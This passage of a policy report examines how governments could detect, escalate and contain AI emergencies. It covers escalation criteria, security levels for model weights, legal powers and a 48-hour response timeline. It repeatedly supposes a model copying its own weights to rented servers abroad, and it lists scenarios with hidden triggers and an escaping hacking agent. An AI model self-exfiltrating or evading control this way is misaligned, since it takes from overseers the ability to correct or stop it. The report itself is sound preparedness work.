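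They also want officials to assume the worst about permanent damage at first and correct the estimate later. Officials estimate D, the share of the original state that nobody can recover, on a scale from 0 to 1. They do so in turn for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and restoring society. The first decision uses the highest value of D that the early evidence allows. If a model has copied itself to a rented server, for example, the cloud provider may be able to switch that machine off, so D for the first stage is low. But as long as nobody can rule out a second copy, D for control is 1. It is then also 1 for the later stages, because nobody can restore a system they don't control. The reasoning, which comes from environmental economics, is that keeping options open has value when an outcome may be permanent and information is still coming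 in. An official who downgrades an incident too early gives up those options.

These criteria give different results for the two versions of the January case. A model that copied itself to a rented server meets the third criterion immediately, even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's law would require an injury or a particular kind of deception. In the original version, the developer still has the weights and can shut the model down, so the case passes the first seven steps and ends as a near-miss. It leads to an alert only if officials think the escape would have caused severe harm, which is the same forecast that the duty officer couldn't make.

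Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten real incidents and on invented variants. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked well for events with a clear beginning and an obvious role for AI, such as a state's use of Anthropic's coding tool for espionage. Psychological harm to chatbot users was much harder to assess. It reached the escalation level only because it crossed borders, and the criteria would keep it there permanently because the harm is continuous. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden rise instead, as banks do with fraud losses.

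The test also shows how easily careful people can apply the same criteria inconsistently, even when they wrote the criteria themselves and had weeks to think. The second criterion excludes no field, but the team discarded a case of military targeting because it was military. For a wave of sexualised deepfake images, one passage attributes the escalation to the combined severity of the harm, while another attributes it to the spread across borders because the severity never reached the threshold. Ten hand-picked cases also can't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

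### Do fixed triggers help?

The main argument for fixed triggers is that they make officials quicker and more willing to raise an alarm. A junior official who wakes a cabinet member over an incident with no victims takes a personal risk unless they can point to a rule. Companies would also know beforehand what to report. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move past a set limit because a crash can develop faster than people can discuss it. In 2010, nearly a trillion dollars of market value temporarily disappeared within fifteen minutes. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the British policy institute Chatham House, also want governments to define in advance the conditions that activate their crisis powers.

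One argument against thresholds is that people start to argue about the threshold instead of the danger. Anthropic and METR, for example, have still not settled their disagreement over Anthropic's early-warning threshold after nearly four months. Legal wording makes this worse. Gomez and colleagues consider one EU criterion, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, almost impossible to check under time pressure. A threshold can also reassure people when a case falls just short of it. OpenAI closed a user's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the case did not meet its internal standard for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a mass shooting.

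Each argument is right about different triggers. A stock exchange can use automatic halts because it measures the price itself, everyone sees the same number, and trading can resume in a few minutes if the halt was a mistake. "A copy of the weights is outside the company's network" is fairly close to that kind of trigger, since logs can often confirm it, but "the model poses a materially higher catastrophic risk" is not. Where officials can't find an observable condition, a trigger will probably cause as much delay as it prevents.

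How strict a trigger should be also depends on how disruptive the resulting action is. If meeting it only obliges six named people to join a call within two hours, a false alarm does little harm and a loose threshold is fine. An order to shut down a data centre needs a stricter threshold and a person who answers for the decision. Wilkinson and colleagues attach democratic accountability to their trigger conditions, which is sensible because people may be tempted to declare a condition met when doing so releases emergency powers. Even for calls, though, the threshold can be too loose, because people will stop taking them seriously if there are too many. Gomez and colleagues warn that escalating on weak evidence can erode confidence in the whole process.

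Planners can also decide beforehand what happens when people disagree about which level applies. The simplest rule is that the higher level applies until someone shows that it is wrong. The call can then take place before the dispute is settled.

### Warning other governments

Once the January warning has reached the right person in Washington, that person may have to contact another government. The rented server could be in Singapore, or an escaped American model could disable a foreign power grid and the government there could mistake it for an American attack. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, and who would keep communication channels open if the normal ones failed. Gomez and colleagues leave the division of responsibilities open and let each country adjust the exact thresholds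 to its own tolerance for risk. Adjustable thresholds make the scheme easier to accept, but two governments could apply it to the same incident and only one of them might decide to contact the other.

Wilkinson and colleagues examined how earlier crises led to cooperation, using case studies of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19. They also mention the Chernobyl disaster, which led to agreement on nuclear safety norms. Governments did best when they could use existing institutions, experts and monitoring. The Chatham House case studies point to four influences on the outcome: whether people see the incident as a crisis or an isolated failure, whether someone has concentrated and legitimate authority, whether channels for coordination exist, and whether the main players' interests align. The first bears directly on escalation, because a government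 that sees an escaped model as one company's failure won't alert anyone.

The study is mostly about the rules that countries might agree on after a disaster, and its three cases, chosen for their lessons, can't prove much about the first hours of one. Its practical advice is still useful for those hours. It recommends diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War's "red phones", and standing contacts between technical experts like those that exist in cybersecurity. It also recommends that governments give their AI safety institutes formal mandates and money for crisis response. Governments formed an international network of these institutes in 2024, so the experts have a way to get to know each other. Without a formal mandate, though, an evaluator in London who gets a worried message from Washington can explain it to a minister but has no duty to do so by a set time.

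The link between the West and China matters most and is the weakest. On 5 December 2026 the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for crisis hotlines and incident reporting between the two, according to Business Standard's *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*. Two days earlier, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), the Greek version of a Foreign Affairs essay, had described the two powers' attempts to cooperate on AI safety as weak and overshadowed by distrust. Trager sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now and proposes an international body for technical standards instead. Meanwhile, China has started the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes as a perceived rival to American-led efforts.

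A hotline would require much less of the American and Chinese governments than a treaty, since neither would have to slow its AI development or open its laboratories. It would be most valuable if Beijing mistook an attack by an escaped American model for one ordered by Washington. Washington could explain that the model had escaped and that nobody had ordered the attack, but Beijing might not believe it, since a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing. Washington would also be reluctant to share the logs that could prove its claim, because they would reveal how the model works. Chinese and American experts would have a better chance of convincing each other if they had already agreed on what evidence to exchange and had exchanged some over a minor incident.

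In the autumn, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, jointly called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain did not sign, though its AI minister said the government would consider a law on reporting serious AI incidents. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which gives British officials a clearer place to send a warning.

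The part on disclosing incidents could become the basis for calls between governments, but only if the text goes beyond the principle and specifies which incidents count, how many hours a government has to report them, and which office in each capital answers. Planners can test this without waiting for the negotiations. The United States and Britain could send each other an invented warning one weekend, without telling the duty officers in advance, and measure how long it takes to reach a minister.

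## Testing prevention: what must be in place before the emergency

A warning can reach the right minister within an hour and still be useless if the necessary safeguard takes three years to build. To test prevention, a planner finds the last moment in a scenario when action would still work and lists everything that must already be working by then. In the stolen-weights scenario, only a few vetted people should have access to the weights by that point, and the network should make it hard to send out such a large file. Nobody can arrange all this in the week when intelligence agencies pick up signs of the theft.

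Planners rarely know when an emergency will come, but they can ask how long the country would remain unprotected if someone ordered a protective measure today. For each measure, they need to know who can order it, how long it takes to build, and what evidence beyond a signed policy or launch announcement would convince a sceptical reviewer that it works.

### Protecting the weights

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024). They interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that each should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

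| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor sign-in, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
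| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because model weights are so large. Copying a one-terabyte file over a connection that carries one megabyte a second takes more than eleven days, which gives guards time to notice. Some of RAND's experts still thought such limits were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgements about what might be enough.

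In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They wrote it for a non-profit task force whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on the parts that take longest to put in place, such as secure buildings and chips that protect the model weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Current commercial chips don't protect the weights this well, and developers have to approach manufacturers while a new chip is still being designed.

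This timetable may be too slow. The draft is mainly meant for a company that is close to fully automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Even if everything goes to plan, the protection could arrive after the model it is meant to protect. Six months is also far longer than the warning in the stolen-weights scenario, so the trigger for activating SL5 has to come well before a theft looks likely. For example, it could be the company's research accelerating by a set amount.

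Thieves may not need a model's weights if they can learn the techniques used to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level approach to these techniques, which an employee can sometimes pass on in a short conversation. Thieves who have only the techniques still need the computing power and data to train a model, so protecting the weights at least delays them.

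A developer's own leaders can order most of these measures today. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. The federal government has so far offered help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the NSA and other agencies until early October to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence on threats, staging mock attacks, making data centres more secure and helping to vet staff. Help with vetting could be especially valuable, since Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against a hostile state.

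Developers can refuse the help, and those that take security least seriously may be the most likely to refuse. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the United States could instead require developers to keep their most powerful models in data centres with no outside connection. It could also announce that it would treat any attempt to steal these models as a threat to national security. A requirement would also cover unwilling companies, but it would slow their research, and RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that reduce productivity.

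A certificate would be weak evidence of security, because under the draft standard a company's own chief security officer can accredit its buildings. An attempted theft is a better test, and RAND includes such attempts in SL4. Testers with an ordinary employee's access could try to remove a dummy file the size of the real weights, and the reviewer would measure how much of it got out before anyone noticed. To test the NSA partnerships, the reviewer would need to check whether anyone at the company already has the security clearance to be told if an analyst learns of a planned theft.

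### Rules on publishing weights

None of this protection matters if the developer decides to publish the weights. A government has roughly four options for what must happen before a release:

- **No rule.** The developer decides. Researchers and defenders get a model that they can study, adapt and run on their own machines without asking anyone. With many models, this may help defence more than attack.
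- **Testing before release.** Somebody measures the model's dangerous abilities first. This costs defenders little, but it prevents nothing unless officials have decided which result would stop the release. Testers also have to try to remove the safeguards, because users will.
- **A safety case.** The developer has to show, with evidence, that the risk is below an acceptable threshold, so doubt counts against release. The difficulty is that the developer has to allow for ways around the safeguards that nobody has found yet.
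- **Prohibition.** The government forbids the release of models that pose a credible threat to national security. This is the surest way to stop a domestic company, but defenders also lose the model, and officials may never find out whether the ban was necessary.

Wasil and colleagues would apply the last two only to a small group of models, chosen by the computing power used in training or by what they can do. For those models, I expect testing with a stopping point to be the easiest rule to defend, with a safety case when the results are unclear.

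In the United States, pre-release testing is voluntary, but officials have sometimes intervened anyway. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, as Horizon reported. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the government eventually lifted an export ban on Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model. These cases show that officials can act quickly without a new law, though the industry complained about the inconsistency. It is less clear that export controls could stop a company from publishing weights in the United States. A reviewer can ask officials who could stop a release planned for next Friday, under what legal power, and whether the order is already drafted.

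The best open models are Chinese and some months behind the American frontier, and American rules do not bind their developers. A ban on an American release may therefore delay a dangerous ability by only those months. Such a ban achieves little unless people use the delay to prepare. For example, AI companies have held back their most advanced models so that key partners could repair their software first.

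AI tools spread in the same way. Hackers recently got into an unclassified system that the CIA uses to collect public information. The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in ‘cybersecurity incident’*, citing the New York Times, says investigators believe the hackers may have used ARTEX, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer reportedly developed and released this year.

Planners can allow for this by running each scenario twice, once with an American model and once with a Chinese model that anyone can download. In the second version, Washington has to rely on barriers outside the model. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in RAND's exercises on an AI-generated virus disagreed about whether to restrict models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Better biological surveillance and early warning, the capability they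 ranked highest, would help no matter who made the model.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A person with a design for a pathogen still has to make it, and may order the DNA from a commercial supplier. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening can stop a buyer regardless of which AI model helped them. But Wasil and colleagues point out that a model could design a pathogen whose sequence differs from known ones, and screening would probably miss it. To catch it, suppliers would need to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does.

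The American rules have been unsettled since 2025. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework requiring recipients of federal research money to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover private purchases. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. A reviewer should first establish which text now applies, whether it covers private buyers, and who checks that suppliers comply.

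The White House can attach conditions to research money, but requiring every supplier in the country to screen would take a law from Congress. Suppliers that already screen could probably tighten their checks within months. Passing a law and hiring inspectors would take longer, and foreign suppliers could still sell to buyers abroad.

Reviewers can test suppliers' screening by placing disguised orders. With official permission, they would order harmless sequences that a good system should flag, including some that AI has altered, and split a few of them into parts ordered from different suppliers. The share of orders delivered is a better measure of screening than the number of companies that have signed a pledge.

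### Repairing software flaws

The cybersecurity clearinghouse that the president ordered in June now exists. The White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle in mid-July, about six weeks after the order. People who use AI to find flaws can report them through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. The clearinghouse is supposed to remove duplicates and confirm that the flaws are real. Engineers from government and industry then decide which to fix first.

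SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but under this scheme a hospital or power company can ignore the advice. Senator Mark Warner argued that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

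The clearinghouse launched in six weeks, but making it effective may take much longer. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, warned that the Carnegie Mellon centre has too few analysts and that reports could wait for weeks or months. The article also reports that hackers can now use AI to write attack code within minutes of a flaw's discovery. In March, the security company Mandiant found that patches lagged behind such code by an average of seven days. Once published, a patch protects only those who install it. After hackers exploited a flaw in the widely used Log4j software in 2021, finding and repairing the affected products took months, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

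Some critics doubt that the clearinghouse should exist. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well and that Congress had given CISA the task of raising awareness. He would rather see that agency rebuild its staff and its relationships with infrastructure operators.

A central store of unrepaired flaws would also attract hackers. The recent breach at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, did not involve Gold Eagle, but it won't reassure companies deciding whether to share their weaknesses. Banks also worry about who will see their scan results. Treasury promised to keep the results private and away from regulators, but American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* finds that promise hard to reconcile with Gold Eagle's task of sharing findings across government.

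The strongest case for Gold Eagle is that the government knows more than most companies about what foreign hackers are after, so it can tell a water utility which of a hundred flaws to repair this week. That would be useful even if the clearinghouse handled only a small share of all reports.

Moussouris wants officials to record a baseline now, because otherwise nobody will know whether the scheme helped. The number of reports received is a poor measure, since AI can produce them in enormous quantities. A reviewer could track twenty serious flaws, count the days until nine in ten of the affected hospitals had installed the patch, and compare that with the time taken for similar flaws from before July.

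### Backup systems for essential services

Operators can't patch some specialised industrial systems, and attackers will reach others before operators patch them. The harm then depends on whether the service can continue without its computers. A hospital needs paper records and offline copies of its data. A power company needs manual controls, and any organisation that relies on one AI model needs a way to operate without it.

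FinCEN took some of its systems offline after the breach and excused firms that could not file their reports. It could do so because a financial report can usually wait a few days. An intensive care unit can't suspend its work, so it needs a substitute ready before anyone disconnects the main system.

The government can give direct orders about its own property. In late September, according to The Post Millennial, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive meant to let military bases run for at least three months without outside support. For privately owned services, the owner usually decides unless a regulator steps in. Owners pay for spare equipment that may sit unused for years, while much of the benefit goes to the public, so many will probably buy too little without a rule or a subsidy.

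Some preparations take much longer than others. A hospital can print forms and train a ward in weeks, but a power company may wait years for a large replacement transformer. Planners should therefore ask about particular pieces of equipment, because an organisation can promise resilience in general while lacking one part that everything else depends on.

The best evidence comes from disconnecting the service under safe conditions. A base that claims it can last three months could cut itself off from the power grid and outside networks for a weekend, measure the fuel, food and spare parts it uses, and estimate how long its stocks would last. A hospital could run one ward on paper for a day, with the computers still available if a patient were in danger. The reviewer should choose the date and give little notice, because managers who have a month to prepare can borrow staff and fill the fuel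 tanks.

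## Testing response: plans, legal powers and people

When prevention has failed and the warning has reached the right official, that official needs a written plan, a legal power and a team, and the response may fail if any one of these is missing. Engineers who know which machine to disconnect can't proceed if its owner refuses and no law covers the case. A well-drafted order is useless if nobody at the agency can read the logs that show where to send it.

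A planner can split the response into tasks and ask about the plan, the power and the team for each. If a model has copied itself to rented computers, the tasks are roughly these:

- Confirm the escape. Somebody has to read the developer's logs and find the rented machines.
- Contain it by stopping the copies and securing the original.
- Preserve evidence for the people who will look for the cause.
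- Keep essential services running if hospitals or power companies depend on the same model or the same cloud provider.
- Tell the public what has happened and what, if anything, people should do.
- Recover, which includes deciding when the developer may use the model again.

These tasks can conflict. Switching off a machine stops the copy of the model running on it but also erases the machine's working memory, which may hold the only record of where else the model has sent its weights. The provider should therefore cut the network connection first, copy the memory and disks, and then turn the machine off. An engineer who has never seen those steps in writing may well turn the machine off first.

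### What the existing plans cover

The main federal plan for cyber emergencies, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, dates from 2016. It divides the work into four lines of effort, which CISA kept when it set out to revise the plan. CISA helps victims protect their systems (asset response), and the FBI investigates and disrupts the attackers (threat response). Intelligence agencies support both, and the victim looks after its own operations.

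The revision has been slow. CISA (2023) expected to publish the new plan by the end of 2024. That December it released the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment that did not represent the government's final position. Comments closed on 14 February 2025, and CISA was still offering the draft in August 2025. Anyone relying on the plan should first ask CISA which text is in force.

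The four lines of effort suit an emergency with an attacker and a victim. If an escaped model broke into hospitals, CISA could help the hospitals while the FBI traced the intrusion. But if the model had copied itself without hurting anyone, the FBI would have no obvious attacker to disrupt, and the closest thing to a victim would be the company that built the model.

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. The playbook explains how AI companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about attacks and weaknesses. It doesn't put anyone in command or create any powers. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the playbook's definition of an "AI cybersecurity incident" as a starting point. It calls for a federal definition that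 distinguishes attacks on AI systems, attacks carried out with AI, and failures or misuse of AI that spread to essential services or threaten national security.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has two items on incident response. Several agencies are to update CISA's playbooks for federal departments to account for AI, and the Department of Homeland Security is to set up a centre where operators of essential services can share information about AI threats. In November 2025, CNAS still described both as work to be done. It wanted AI companies to help write the updates and join the centre, since they and the cloud providers will probably see an incident first.

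Updating the playbooks could still leave a gap. Their incident section applies to confirmed or suspected malicious activity, so an official could reasonably decide that it doesn't cover a model that escaped through a design error. Guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 covers such escapes, but it is addressed to developers. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, says that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. CNAS acknowledges that some planning may be happening out of public view, so a planner with a security clearance should ask about it before concluding that no plan exists.

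RAND has done the most work on loss of control. Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks give no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures, because firewalls and malware detection, though essential, may not contain a capable model.

A government plan could start with steps identified in RAND's exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which players had to respond to a huge cyberattack before they knew who was behind it. The players picked out steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening critical infrastructure defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Officials could start on these on the first evening, while investigators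 were still trying to identify the attacker.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Listing these incidents does not prevent them, but it makes it harder for a ministry to claim that AI emergencies fall outside its remit.

In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, published *Preparing for AI security incidents* in September 2025. Its framework, modelled on British planning for biological threats, aims to anticipate, prevent, prepare for and respond to such incidents. The 34 proposals include compulsory incident reports and regular exercises with the leading AI companies. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the paper, told TIME that his approach accepts that dangerous models will be more widely used than anyone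 would ideally want, and prepares for the consequences. This makes the proposals easier to pass in a country that wants AI investment, but it also relies heavily on the response working.

### Which laws could stop a model

Congress has not passed a law for stopping a dangerous AI model, so American officials would have to use laws written for other purposes. Those laws are better suited to obtaining data than to stopping a model. The times below are rough estimates, except the one for CISA's directives.

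| Law | What officials could do with it | How fast | Main weakness in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act | Make a cloud provider keep a customer's records, then obtain them through a warrant or other legal process | Minutes to ask the provider to keep them, hours or days to get them | It stops nothing, and may not cover a developer's records about its own model |
| Ordinary search warrant | Search a developer or provider and seize evidence | Hours or days | A judge must find probable cause that there is evidence of a crime |
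| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Block transactions with foreign states, companies or people | As soon as the president signs an order | The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first and collect information from industry | Days or weeks | Its main purpose is to make companies produce things |
| CISA emergency directive | Make civilian agencies disconnect a product | Hours or days | It doesn't bind private companies, except where they run federal systems |
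| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Close or take over communications facilities | As soon as the president issues a proclamation | It requires war or a threat of war |

CISA's directives show how fast a government can act when its legal power is clear. In 2024, after a supplier disclosed a critical flaw in its remote-access software, the agency gave civilian departments two days to disconnect the software. Military and intelligence systems are exempt from CISA's orders, but the NSA can issue similar ones for them.

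Declaring a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act lets the president activate more than 130 other laws, as CNAS explains, but the Act itself grants no new powers. Planners still have to name the law they would use to stop the model. The key powers of the Defense Production Act had expired by 1 November 2025 without Congress renewing them, so planners also need to check that law's current status beforehand.

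Lawyers disagree about what several of these laws cover. IEEPA doesn't allow the president to restrict "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for that reason. A developer could argue that model weights are also informational materials, and the government would probably reply that they are more like a machine than a film. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, but critics objected that Congress had meant the act for mobilising industry. CNAS thinks the act could help mainly in narrow cases that directly involve defence suppliers. Section 706 was written for telephones and telegraphs, and lawyers dispute whether it applies to the internet.

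New rules or laws would take longer. An agency with good cause can skip the usual consultation, but it still needs a statute that lets it regulate the developer, and agencies have been criticized for overusing this shortcut. Congress passed its main COVID-19 relief law a little over a week after negotiations began, which was very fast for Congress but still several times longer than the 48 hours that Wasil and colleagues allow for halting a dangerous project.

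In many cases officials wouldn't have to compel anybody. A cloud provider can usually suspend a customer who breaks its terms, and a developer that has reported an escape probably wants help. But even a willing company's lawyers may worry that customers will sue if it cuts them off because an official asked by telephone, and a written order would protect the company as well as compel it to act.

British ministers have a broader power on paper, under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, to make temporary regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. They can use it only if the emergency threatens serious damage to, for example, human welfare, and existing law is inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Ministers did not use this power even for COVID-19. An escaped AI model that has hurt nobody might meet the test, since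 a threat is enough, but someone would have to persuade ministers of that overnight.

According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded that the government lacks the powers it would need in a crisis. Given the 2004 act, this sounds too strong. Shaffer Shane makes the more practical point that laws written 20 or 50 years ago were never meant for this technology, and that ministers who need something done within hours may find the levers they pull are "not really attached to anything". His report proposes powers to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models.

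The closest measure in Parliament was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update 2018 rules on protecting essential services. According to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, the bill had reached its report stage in the Commons in May 2026. As introduced, it would extend those rules to large data centres and let ministers direct regulated organisations when national security is at risk. That power might be enough to have a machine in a British data centre switched off, but it would be much harder to enforce against a developer in the United States.

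### When copies have spread

An order binds only the person who receives it, so officials have to know where copies of the model are. A frontier model needs many specialised chips to run at full speed, and relatively few companies rent these out in quantity. In the first hours, officials may be able to reach most of the places where a copy could be running by phoning those companies. But the weights can also sit unused on cheap storage almost anywhere, under an account that looks like any other customer's, so stopping every running copy doesn't show that the model is gone.

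If copies of the model cross borders, the legal problem becomes harder because each country has its own rules on searching a data centre. Some governments may also prefer to keep the model for themselves. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices.

The remaining options are drastic. In a 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer made a preliminary study of three ways to fight an AI that had spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools built to hunt it. The pulse would come from a nuclear explosion and could wreck electronics over a huge area, including those that hospitals need. An internet shutdown would require the cooperation of many governments and companies, and would also cut responders off from each other. AI tools would do less damage,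 but someone would have to build and test them before the emergency and be confident of controlling them.

The harm these options could cause is a good reason to prepare small, precise ones. Officials are also more likely to approve a necessary shutdown if they know it will not cut off food, medicine or electricity.

### Finding experts within days

Most people who understand frontier models work outside government. O’Brien, Williams and colleagues, in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, examined in November 2025 how quickly the United States could bring them in. The report, which the Institute for Law & AI and two other research groups wrote together, has seven scenarios that the authors consider plausible within two to five years:

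- A company releases a model that can work out classified details of American satellite coverage from public sources.
- A military warning system raises alarms based on bad data and bypasses the two analysts who are supposed to check them.
- A hostile state has hidden a trigger in an AI system that helps run critical infrastructure, and operators can't shut the system down at once without disrupting the service.
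- An American intelligence agency's hacking agent escapes during a test and looks for computing power in the United States, Europe, Russia and China.
- Hackers steal a model that is good at biological design and publish its weights.
- Somebody gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to create and release a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a poison and tries to recruit people online to put it in a reservoir.

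For each scenario, the report lists the kinds of specialist the government would need. People who test what models can do appear in all seven lists, and researchers who work on understanding and controlling models appear in six. Specialists in defending applications built on top of models appear in none. If the government can prepare only a few dozen people in advance, these lists are a reason to start with the first two groups. The report uses only scenarios in which AI specialists would make a substantial difference, so the lists can't show how often an emergency would require them.

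Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and the highest level, Top Secret with access to compartmented intelligence, takes six months to more than a year. Even a three-month hire would take about 45 times as long as a 48-hour response allows.

Each route also shuts out some of the people it is supposed to bring in. One programme lets the government borrow staff and share the cost with their employers, but it excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier developers. Consultants can come from companies but can't do work that regular employees already do. Many AI researchers in the United States aren't citizens and so can't get the necessary clearance, and past drug use may disqualify others. Researchers with company shares may have to sell them for a few weeks' work. This last problem is awkward when a model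 escapes its developer's control, because the people who know the model best work for that developer and may own shares in it.

O'Brien and colleagues make six recommendations. The cheapest is for every agency to list the AI specialists it already has and the clearances they hold. Agencies could also add crisis clauses to existing contracts and keep some experts on retainer. The other proposals are a new authority to hire from companies, quicker clearances, recruiters who can judge technical candidates, and a national reserve corps. Reservists would be vetted in advance, train together, and have pay and job protection similar to military reservists'. O'Brien and colleagues think only the reserve corps might be enough by itself.

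President Trump ordered something similar in June 2026. His national security memorandum NSPM-11 tells the Office of Personnel Management to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a vetted pool of outside experts whom the government can call on, according to Horizon, which also places technical specialists in federal offices. The reserve is the right idea for this gap, but a vetted pool can be anything from a list of volunteers to a team with security clearances that is ready to deploy. A reviewer should ask how many members could start work in a secure room the next morning, who is allowed to call them, and whether their employers have agreed to release them, since a company facing its own emergency will want to keep its best people.

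CISA has lost a third of its staff, and a reserve of AI researchers also can't replace them. Researchers may know how to recognise an escaped model's traffic, but an emergency response also needs people who know whom to call at four hundred water utilities.

### The first 48 hours

In this variation on the January case, the model has succeeded in copying its weights to a server rented from an American cloud provider. The developer calls CAISI and the NSA at 6 p.m. on Monday 4 January 2027 and is willing to cooperate. The timings below are invented and fairly optimistic.

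| Hours | Step | Plan | Power | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Officials confirm the company's account and identify the rented server | Gap: the October guidance tells companies what to report, but not what officials do next | The company's consent | CAISI and the NSA, if both have someone on call |
| 2–4 | The FBI asks the cloud provider to keep all records of the account | Ordinary investigative practice | Stored Communications Act | FBI |
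| 4–8 | The provider disconnects the server, copies its memory and disks, and turns it off | Gap: no public plan sets out these steps | The provider's contract with its customer; gap if it refuses | The provider's engineers, with advice from the developer |
| 8–12 | The developer stops the original model and locks down its weights | The developer's own plan, if it has one | Gap: officials can only ask | The developer's security staff, and the NSA if they have a partnership |
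| 12–20 | Investigators study the copied disks and find that the weights also went to a server in Singapore | Gap | Consent or a warrant | Partial gap: the FBI needs outside help to understand the model |
| 20–28 | Washington asks Singapore to stop the second copy | Gap: no agreed procedure for AI | Singapore's law | The State Department, the FBI and their contacts in Singapore |
| 24–30 | CISA tells other cloud providers what to look for, and warns hospitals that use the developer's models to get their backups ready | National Cyber Incident Response Plan | None needed for a warning | CISA, with its reduced staff |
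| 30–36 | The White House makes a public statement | Gap: no public draft exists | None needed | Press officers, and an expert to check the text |
| 36–48 | Officials decide who will keep searching for copies and when the developer may restart the model | Gap | Gap: officials can't clearly forbid a restart | Outside experts, if the reserve is ready |

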